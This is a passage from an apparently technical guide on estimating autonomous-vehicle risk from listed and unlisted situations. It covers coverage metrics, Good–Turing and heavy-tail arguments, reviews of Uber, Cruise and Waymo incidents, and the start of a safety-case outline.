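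## Can the risk from listed and unlisted situations be given a number?

Situation coverage gives the same weight to a cell that the courier robot meets every day and one that it meets once a year. This helps testers find faults, but it doesn't tell a developer how often the robot will hurt somebody. For that, the developer can use the same kind of weighted sum as for the failure rate per mile, with each cell's exposure (how often it occurs in real operation) as the weight. If eᵢ is the share of encounters in cell i and hᵢ is the probability of harm in one, the risk per encounter is

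R = Σ eᵢhᵢ.

The sum includes only the cells on the list, so the developer also has to estimate how often the robot will meet unlisted situations and how much harm they could cause.

### Adding up the listed situations

Here is the sum for three cells, with invented numbers.

| Road surface | Share of encounters | Probability of harm | Harm per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.949 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 |
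| Wet | 0.050 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 |
| Snow | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 10.00 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 11.45 |

Only one encounter in a thousand is on snow, but snow accounts for 87% of the risk. Halving the probability of harm on snow would lower the total risk by 44%, compared with 4% for the same improvement on dry roads. If a hard winter tripled the share of snowy encounters, the total risk would rise to about 31 per million with no change to the robot.

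Car engineers usually divide risk further. ISO 26262 uses exposure, severity and controllability, which is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, ISO 21448 adds how often a triggering condition occurs, but doesn't define it formally. For the car that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the developer needs to know how often the car passes such a sign and how often another car is following too closely to stop. Multiplying these frequencies gives the right answer only if the two events are independent. If the sign is on a stretch of road where traffic bunches up, the product will be too low.

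The same paper describes a method by de Gelder and others, who estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route, and severity and controllability from simulations. One objection is that exposure depends on the vehicle. A cautious robot that leaves long gaps may have more cars cutting in ahead of it than a human driver would. The simulations also included two triggering conditions without accounting for how often each occurs.

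Rare cells such as snow are a problem for random simulation as well. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where almost every combination of speed and distance is safe, so random testing mostly covers safe ones. In importance sampling, testers run the dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then correct for this by weighting each failure by the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the tests. Suppose snow occurs in one encounter in 10,000, testers put it in half of their 1,000 runs, and the robot fails in 50 of those 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Plain random testing would need about a million runs to produce ten such failures.

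*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) applied an adaptive form of importance sampling to a complete driving system on a simulated highway. The method estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation. But the correction relies on knowing the real probabilities, so if snow is ten times as common as the testers believe, their estimate of the accident risk from snow is ten times too low. A situation that the simulator never generates contributes nothing to the estimate.

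### A warehouse vehicle that moves between situations

The sum treats each encounter separately, but one situation can turn into another. Proma and colleagues modelled these changes with a Markov chain in their warehouse study, which describes a vehicle's surroundings with four yes-or-no questions. A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state in a single step. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so they aren't affected by how long the vehicle has been in that state or what happened before.

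The model has one state for each of the 16 combinations of answers (door, fixed obstacle, person, other vehicle) and a failure state that the vehicle can't leave. These are the probabilities when the answer to all four questions is no:

| What happens in the next step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.85 |
| The vehicle passes through a door | 0.06 |
| Another vehicle appears | 0.05 |
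| A person appears | 0.03 |
| The vehicle fails | 0.01 |

Once another vehicle is present, the probability of failure rises to 0.076 per step. The chance of meeting another vehicle in the first step and failing in the second is 0.05 × 0.076 = 0.0038. A program called a model checker adds up the chances of all such paths to failure.

A vehicle that starts with another vehicle nearby has a 0.44 chance of failing in fewer than ten steps, and one that starts with nothing nearby has a 0.20 chance. If nothing ever came near the vehicle that starts alone, a 0.01 chance of failing at each of nine steps would give a total of only 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09. More than half of its risk therefore comes from situations it meets later, which a developer would miss by looking only at the starting situation.

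Proma and colleagues describe the probabilities as empirical, but they do not report how many tests they ran or how long a step lasts. They call the case study a preliminary assessment that illustrates the method. The numbers are best treated as illustrative too, because a real warehouse would be unlikely to accept a vehicle with a 20% chance of failing within nine steps. The ranking is also odd, because the safest starting situation, with a 0.11 chance of failure, has an obstacle, a person and another vehicle all present. This could be true if the vehicle moves very slowly in crowded surroundings, but Proma and colleagues do not explain it.

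An estimated probability is less certain when it comes from fewer tests. One failure in 100 steps and 100 failures in 10,000 steps both give an estimate of 0.01, but with one failure in 100 steps, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0003 to 0.054. The model checker's answer, given to ten decimal places, would not show this uncertainty.

Proma and colleagues left another gap in the model by dropping four situations that they assumed to be unobserved. In all four, the vehicle passes through a door with a fixed obstacle in its path. The team's hazard analysis had identified doorways as critical and required the vehicle to slow down in them, yet the model assigns a blocked doorway a probability of zero.

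Suppose the vehicle had gone through doors 300 times and never found one blocked. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of doorways could still be blocked. If the vehicle failed at every blocked doorway, this would add up to 0.01 to its chance of failure at each doorway. A developer could keep the four situations in the model with upper limits like this one. The calculated risk would be higher, but it would no longer fall just because the tests had missed a situation.

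### Checking a list against recordings

The warehouse team at least knew which four situations were missing, because the grid included them. To find situations that nobody has listed, a developer can search recordings of real traffic for moments that no entry describes.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried this on highD, a public set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the one under test and used a program to search its surroundings for ten categories of scenario, such as a car cutting in ahead. The program found over 200,000 scenarios.

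They propose four measures of coverage:

| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Does each category have at least n scenarios with each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "car at left side"? | 100% for n = 10, lower for n = 100 |
| Time | Does at least one scenario cover each moment? | About 75% |
| Road users | Does each nearby vehicle have a main part in some scenario? | 100% only for vehicles less than 10 m ahead in the same lane |
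| Road users over time | Does it have such a part for as long as it is nearby? | Similar or slightly lower |

The tag measure is closest to situation coverage. It has 18 × 10 = 180 combinations, and a combination with fewer than n examples counts partially. By the published counts, coverage at n = 100 is about 97%, even though one combination has only 12 examples. In that combination, the vehicle under test changes lane with another car behind it while a third vehicle moves to the right.

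The time measure is better for finding what is missing from the list. In the quarter of moments that no scenario covered, the vehicle had nobody around it, or nobody whose actions matched one of the ten categories. Vehicles behind it scored low on the measure for road users, because only one category involved a vehicle that could stay behind throughout. A developer could use results like these to decide which categories to add.

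However, adding one category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise coverage of time from 75% to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that two vague categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also cover every moment. False detections can raise the score too. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, meaning whether the recordings and scenarios contain all the relevant details, and leave measuring completeness to future work. If a drone's video doesn't show a vehicle, no one can tell from the four measures that it is missing. A perfect score on motorway recordings would also provide no information about the pedestrians in the courier's suburb.

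### How long until every type has turned up?

A developer who extends the recordings needs to know when to stop. The simplest version of this question is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect picture cards without knowing which card is in each packet.

Suppose the 60 combinations of junction and road user are equally common and turn up at random. When k of them are still missing, the next encounter has a k/60 chance of supplying one, so the average wait is 60/k encounters. Adding the waits gives

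60 × (1/60 + 1/59 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 281.

The first 30 combinations take about 41 encounters to see, and the last one alone takes 60. The wait is much longer in practice because real situations are not equally common. If a lorry at a dead end turns up once in 10,000 encounters, the developer will wait 10,000 encounters on average to see one.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows all the types. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, adapt it to types that nobody has seen. They sort the driving data into types and work out how common each one is, then add an imaginary type with a chosen frequency. A program draws types at random until it has drawn every one, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. They find how many draws were enough in 95% of the repetitions. If the developer has collected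 more scenarios than this and found no new type, they conclude that the list is complete down to the chosen frequency.

They tried the method on four distributions, one from US driving data and three fictional. The last row of the table shows the 3/n rule's result for the imaginary type alone.

| Known types | Frequency of the rarest | Scenarios needed if the new type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
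|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, highway (fictional) | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45, highway (fictional) | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6, city (US data) | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30, city (fictional) | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| 3/n rule | | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the simulation gives almost the same answer as the rule. Two values in the last column are about 11% higher, and Hauer and colleagues do not explain why. The long simulation is useful mainly when some known types are also very rare, as in the fourth distribution.

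Hauer and colleagues admit that the frequency of the imaginary type is difficult to choose. One way is to start from the harm it could do. Suppose the courier has one encounter per mile, and an unlisted type of encounter kills somebody one time in ten. If one encounter in ten million were of that type, it would by itself cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Ruling it out would take about 30 million encounters.

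The method also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the places where the vehicle will work. Successive scenes from one drive are seldom independent. Hauer and colleagues point out that a developer who collects data only in flat country is unlikely to find the situations that are common in the mountains.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, repeated the calculation with the highD recordings. They used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes into categories by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. To rule out a new type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. Their 9,841 scenes were therefore enough only with 64 categories. These figures are approximate, because the full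 calculation would have required trillions of simulations and they ran 100,000.

Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of known types does not affect the result. The two studies are less at odds than that suggests, because finer categories include rarer ones, and rare known types also raised the requirement in Hauer's fourth distribution. The figure for 128 categories is about three times 9,841, which is what the calculation gives if one category contains a single scene and so has an estimated frequency of 1 in 9,841. A developer who splits categories until one has a single example will always need at least three times as much data as they have. Merging categories avoids this, but it may put a harmless scene and a dangerous one in the same category.

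### How likely is the next encounter to be new?

A list that passes this test may still leave out a large share of the robot's encounters, because the test applies to each missing type separately. If 5,000 types are missing and each makes up one encounter in 100,000, none is common enough to make the list fail a test set at 1 in 10,000, but together they account for 5% of all encounters.

The Good–Turing estimate addresses the total. It puts the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type at

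u ≈ f₁ ÷ n,

where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If the courier has logged 10,000 encounters and 40 types appear once, u is about 0.4%, or one new type in every 250 encounters.

This works because the next encounter should be in much the same position as an encounter taken out of the log and compared with the rest. The one taken out is "new" if its type occurred only once in the log, and repeating this for every encounter gives 40 new ones out of 10,000. The estimate requires no guess about how many types exist, but the next encounter has to come from the same conditions as the log, so a summer log can't be used to estimate the chance of a new type in winter.

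According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs. If no input has yet caused an error, the chance that the next input will cause one is at most the chance that it will do something new, because an error would be new. This bound would apply to a robot only if every harmful encounter counted as a new type, but a robot that has safely passed 50 cyclists can still hit the next one, which is a familiar type of encounter.

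Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which appeared only once. This gives an estimated chance of a new meaning of 3 ÷ 15 = 0.20, close to their assumed true value of 0.21. With such a small sample, one more or one fewer meaning that appeared only once would have changed the estimate to 0.27 or 0.13. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 0.5 when single appearances dominate the sample, which gives 0.204 here. In their tests on artificial distributions, the corrected estimate predicted the chance of something new about as well as the plain one.

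Deciding what counts as a type is a more serious difficulty for developers. The first ice-cream van is nothing new if the courier's log has one entry for "van", but it is a new type if the log also records what is on the roof. A developer who used only two broad categories would soon have seen both many times and would get an estimate of 0%, while one who counted every encounter as a different type would get 100%.

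*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from body-worn sensors, which a program uses to recognise activities such as walking. With two people's data, dividing the 14 activities by sensor tilt gave 44 states, and dividing those by movement intensity gave 78. Pal and colleagues measure the probability of being in a state with too few examples, since a learned component may need more than one. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. They found about the same percentage for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

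Pal and colleagues call their method a Good–Turing framework, but they calculated these percentages from observed frequencies, which give any state with no examples a probability of zero. The percentages therefore show how thinly the existing data are spread but don't really estimate the unseen, and the true share with too few examples could be higher. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each state by the consequences of an error, so that a developer wouldn't treat a rare harmless activity like a rare dangerous one.

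To turn the chance of something new into a risk, the developer has to multiply it by the probability of harm in a new type of encounter, h_new. The total is then

R = (1 − u) Σ eᵢhᵢ + u × h_new.

Nobody can measure h_new directly, but the courier's log contains some evidence. Every type on the list was new once, so the developer can check how the robot behaved the first time it met each one. Suppose the log has 200 types and the robot caused no harm in any of these first encounters. By the 3/n rule, h_new could still be as high as 1.5%. Multiplying by 0.4% gives a bound of 60 harmful encounters per million, about five times the total for the three listed road surfaces. The actual risk may be far lower, but showing that would take many more first encounters, and new types become harder to find as the list grows.

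### The heavy tail

Some engineers doubt that a developer can find enough of the missing types by driving. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes whatever it finds.

| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
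|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Share of types met in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Rate of surprises after the fixes | Close to zero, with luck | Once in 1.01 million miles |

In the world with many types, the developer finds and fixes about 1,000 problems, but this makes the vehicle only 1% safer. Surprises in this world have a heavy tail, meaning the rare types are so numerous that together they account for much of the total number of surprises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might therefore never make a vehicle acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios could be unaffordable, even if the vehicle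 handles all the known ones well.

These arguments describe what would follow if the tail were heavy. Koopman's slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his numbers are examples, not measurements. A developer that recorded repeats as well as new types of surprise could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out whether its vehicle faces a heavy tail. After a billion miles, each vehicle would have met about 1,000 surprises. With 100 types, almost none would have occurred just once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 would have occurred just once, and the estimate would be 99%. The difference would already be visible after 200 million miles, when each vehicle would have met about 200 surprises. The first vehicle would have met about 27 types just once, and the second nearly 200.

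One reply to Koopman is that a single fix can deal with many surprises. Ed Olson, the head of the driverless vehicle company May Mobility, gave the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). A vehicle that slows down for any person carrying a large object does not need separate fixes for disco balls, ladders and mirrors. But in the world with 100,000 types, fixes would have to be very general to make much difference. Surprises would still occur once every 1.1 million miles if each of the 1,000 fixes also dealt with nine other types, and the rate would only halve if each dealt with 49 others.

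In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman is pessimistic about such fixes. Many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. A stop sign on a fixed post and one in a road worker's hand look similar but require different behaviour, since the worker may be about to turn the sign round to "slow". Retraining may also fail to correct a mistake, and Koopman suspects this is a particular problem when one neural network handles everything from camera to steering. He thinks learning to handle enough rare situations will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

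Koopman proposes instead that the vehicle recognise when something is unfamiliar and ask a person for help, as driverless taxis already do, so nobody has to list the surprise in advance. If a vehicle recognised 90% of surprises and remote assistants resolved 90% of those safely, 81% would do no harm. The rate of harmful surprises would fall from one per million miles to about one per 5.3 million, however many types of surprise there were. The vehicle's recognition is the weak point, because learned components are often overconfident about things they were not trained on. Assistants also need time to understand what is happening, and they make mistakes.

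Another reply is to measure the total risk directly, without separating listed from unlisted situations. This is feasible for a simple function such as automatic emergency braking, which ISO 21448 uses as an example. The system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people caused one such collision per million kilometres, about three million kilometres without needless braking would show this with 95% confidence. For self-driving vehicles, the distances become impractical. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing. They found that several had potential, but all had substantial gaps or weaknesses and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

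Large fleets now provide some of this evidence. Through June 2026, Waymo's fleet had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death in 271.3 million driverless miles, including any caused by unlisted situations. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of such crashes is about 7.8, or one per 35 million miles. This limits the combined risk from listed and unlisted situations, whatever the shape of the tail, for the streets, software and remote help involved in those miles. The tail of unlisted situations could still be heavy if most of them end in a stopped car or a minor scrape.

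The crash record can't show whether the fleet is running out of new situations. An operator could show this by fixing its definition of a type of situation and publishing how many types its vehicles met for the first time in each successive million miles. That number should fall quickly if a few hundred types account for most surprises, but it would stay almost level for hundreds of millions of miles if surprises have a heavy tail, spread across a great many rare types. Koopman expects operators to meet more rare situations as they send more vehicles to more cities, so the operator would need separate counts for new and old places.

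## Which situations have developers missed in service?

Developers seldom publish their lists of situations, so outsiders have to infer them from what the vehicle did and what investigators found. A situation may have been missing from the list, listed but poorly tested, or tested and still mishandled. If the software had a special response to a situation, somebody must have thought of it. It is harder to judge how well the developer tested that response, because official records seldom describe the tests.

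### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records that she was not at a crosswalk.

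The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the software kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 23 metres if it brakes hard. In 1.2 seconds it covers about 21 metres, so even immediate braking at that point would not quite have stopped the car before it reached her.

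Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is the clearest case of developers missing a situation, and the situation was an ordinary one. The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not provided for a pedestrian in the middle of a block. A grid that combined each type of road user with each part of the road would have included this combination.

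The list was only part of the problem. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system while looking at a phone. It cited Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor.

### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

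Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors that led the car to move after the collision. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

Cruise had planned for collisions, since its software distinguished types of impact and had a response to each. These findings do not show whether its engineers had listed a person trapped under the car. If they had, the failure was in perception. Otherwise, one likely reason for the omission is that simulated tests often end at the first impact, so nobody sees what the vehicle does next. The workshop group that analysed the robot waiter had noticed a similar risk of a second accident.

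### A stopped school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

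Waymo's list therefore included both school buses and the need to keep out of their way. The fault came from a conflict between the two that appeared only after engineers changed another part of the software. The recall report doesn't describe Waymo's tests before the August release. The software might have passed a test with a stopped bus, because the fault occurred only when the software judged that the car was blocking somebody.

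This fault may not explain every case. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any occurred before the August release, those had another cause.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary record, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

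In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the number of vehicles involved at 2,895. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but violations that no camera or witness records don't lead to citations. On the present evidence, this situation was listed, but the vehicles still mishandled it at least twice, for different reasons.

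### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed. The table's first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the other two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did |
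|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passed ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone in Phoenix | Reviewed it with the next five |
| 19 April | Five more cars did the same | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
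| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Continued freeway driving for most of this period |
| 9 November | Three more | Stopped freeway trips and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The software had a response to construction zones, so they were on the list. Waymo found that in the May incidents, some cars failed to recognise the zone and others gave priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone, but 11 more incidents followed. It is unclear whether the update made such incidents rarer, because the reports do not give the freeway mileage before and after it.

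California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after another incident, in which one of them tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the state's reason, an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

The first 13 incidents happened on only three dates. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next car to reach them will probably misread them too. The 13 incidents may therefore involve only three or four different layouts, and a developer that treats them as independent will overestimate how much it has learned about closed lanes.

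In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. Waymo says its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. Waymo almost certainly had this situation on its list, because a child hidden by a parked vehicle is a familiar test. The record does not establish whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

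### Recognising that something is wrong

No list of situations is complete, so developers also try to make a vehicle respond safely to unlisted ones. The simplest method is to check whether the vehicle is still within its ODD. Software compares measurements such as rainfall, location and time of day with the ODD's written limits, and the vehicle stops taking jobs or ends its trip when any measurement is outside them.

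This works only for conditions that the ODD defines and the vehicle can detect. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs, so a rule against entering construction zones would not have stopped them.

A car can also detect a hazard and still fail to avoid it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a temporary remedy in which Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather information and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. This moves the decision from the car to the operator, who can make it before the car reaches the water, but it depends on somebody predicting where the flood will be.

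An ODD check would not flag the ice-cream van that confused the courier, because none of the ODD's written limits covers ice-cream vans. To catch such inputs, researchers use detectors that estimate how much an input differs from the training data. One kind, which includes Patel and Jung's lidar detectors, measures how much several separately trained networks disagree. Another measures how far the network's internal response to the input is from its responses to the training examples. Both kinds produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the vehicle treats the input as unfamiliar.

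The threshold trades missed unfamiliar encounters against false alarms, and false alarms soon outnumber real ones when unfamiliar encounters are rare. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In a million encounters, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 106 will be real, so an assistant who answers them all day will get used to replying that nothing is wrong.

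Those error rates are invented, and operators of driverless fleets do not appear to publish their own. In Patel and Jung's 2026 results, the thresholds that met the error limit also rejected most of the real cars, which suggests that the trade-off can be severe. Their detectors worked on individual cars rather than whole situations, so this is only a rough guide.

### When stopping is the hazard

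A vehicle that can't continue safely is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually stopped, in which the chance of a crash is as low as the vehicle can make it. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which means that within its permitted area the vehicle must manage failures and stop safely without a driver taking over. It may stop where it is, pull over, or drive to a safer place first.

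The Cruise taxi pulled over, which would make sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic. With a person underneath, the safest action was to stay still. In Austin, the Waymo car had already stopped safely when it contacted the assistant, and the assistant's answer led it to drive on. A more cautious design might let an assistant keep a car stopped but not release it while the car's own sensors still detected an extended stop arm. That design would leave more cars stuck behind objects that they had mistaken for school buses.

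Stopping can also cause trouble when many vehicles do it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its cars added to the resulting congestion. Waymo had already identified dark traffic lights as a situation to handle. Its software treats a junction with dark lights as an all-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and they waited in the road for replies. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, cites images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

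A queue like this can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case where 20 assistants each take a minute to answer a request and 30 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request will wait 15 minutes. Each car may be doing exactly what its designers intended, and would have passed any test in which it met a dark signal on its own.

The missing factor was therefore how many other cars in the fleet needed help at the same time. A situation space that describes only one vehicle's surroundings cannot represent this number. ESHA might prompt an analyst to consider it under "autonomous systems and other robots", but only if the analyst counted the fleet's own cars as part of the environment.

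During the power cut, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reports that it then began an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts. With this information, a car has less reason to send a request about each dark junction. The account of what went wrong is Waymo's own and does not establish whether the company had ever tested a large number of simultaneous requests.

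### Adding events to the list

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case in the school bus recall on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more common and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent software change on 30 October, and the first cars received it on 5 November, 44 days after the first case. After the flood, by contrast, Waymo restricted its cars the same day. Narrowing the ODD is faster than repairing software because the operator does not have to find the cause first.

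Engineers also have to decide how broadly to define an event when they add it to the list. "School bus on East Oltorf Street, 12 January" would be too narrow to help with anything else. "Stopped bus that other drivers are passing" would produce a range of new tests, and "remote assistant gives a wrong answer" would apply to many situations without buses. The closed lanes suggest that Waymo's engineers either defined the category too narrowly in June or defined it well but tested too few examples, though the record does not show which.

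Monitoring can also miss situations that the vehicle fails to recognise. If a car does not recognise a construction zone, its log may show an uneventful drive, and software that searches the log for construction zones will skip it. Operators therefore need evidence from outside the vehicle. Austin's school buses, for example, carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, and media reports prompted NHTSA's first inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

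New software can also make a vehicle fail in a situation it used to handle. The features for keeping out of the way of buses had caused no known trouble until the August release changed something else. Before each release, a developer should rerun the tests for every situation on the list, including those that appear unrelated to the change, and should not carry over a coverage score from the previous version.

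### The incidents in proportion

Most of these incidents involved Waymo, partly because its fleet drives so much and its recall reports are public. Waymo says that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026, or one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 264,000. The advantage is greater for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The independent study of 50 million miles, which counted more kinds of crashes, found a smaller reduction of 68%.

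So a fleet can mishandle several situations that its developer had listed and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers make these mistakes too; in Austin, five other vehicles passed the bus.

However, crash figures leave out near misses, such as when a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. Even if those incidents were independent, 11 are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. If the fleet grows or drives more on freeways, cars will enter closed lanes more often unless the software improves, and people will be working in some of those lanes.

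## How do the results enter a safety case?

The courier's developer now has a written ODD, ESHA worksheets, a coverage report, thousands of simulator logs and some rough estimates of risk. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe enough for a particular town. The developer connects them in a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the courier stops for pedestrians in light rain". Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing a broad claim into narrower ones.

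In SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The notation has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and context, such as the ODD. A black square marks a point where the developer has to add a further argument about how far to trust that part of the case. One of these squares is on the link to the list of hazardous scenarios, so the developer has to argue that the list is good enough.

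### A fragment for the courier

Suppose the top claim is that the courier is acceptably safe when it delivers parcels on the mapped streets of one town, at up to 50 km/h, in daylight, in rain under 2.5 mm/h. The developer might support it with five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD description matches the town | Street survey, ten years of weather records, recorded drives | Streets and habits change after the survey |
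| The developer searched for hazards systematically | ESHA worksheets with an entry, or a reason for having none, in every category; outside review | Every category may have entries while an important object is missing |
| The tests covered the situation space | Cells exercised, runs per cell, list of empty cells | The robot may behave differently within one cell; a factor may be missing |
| The simulator is faithful | Track tests that repeat a random sample of simulated runs | The track can't reproduce every condition |
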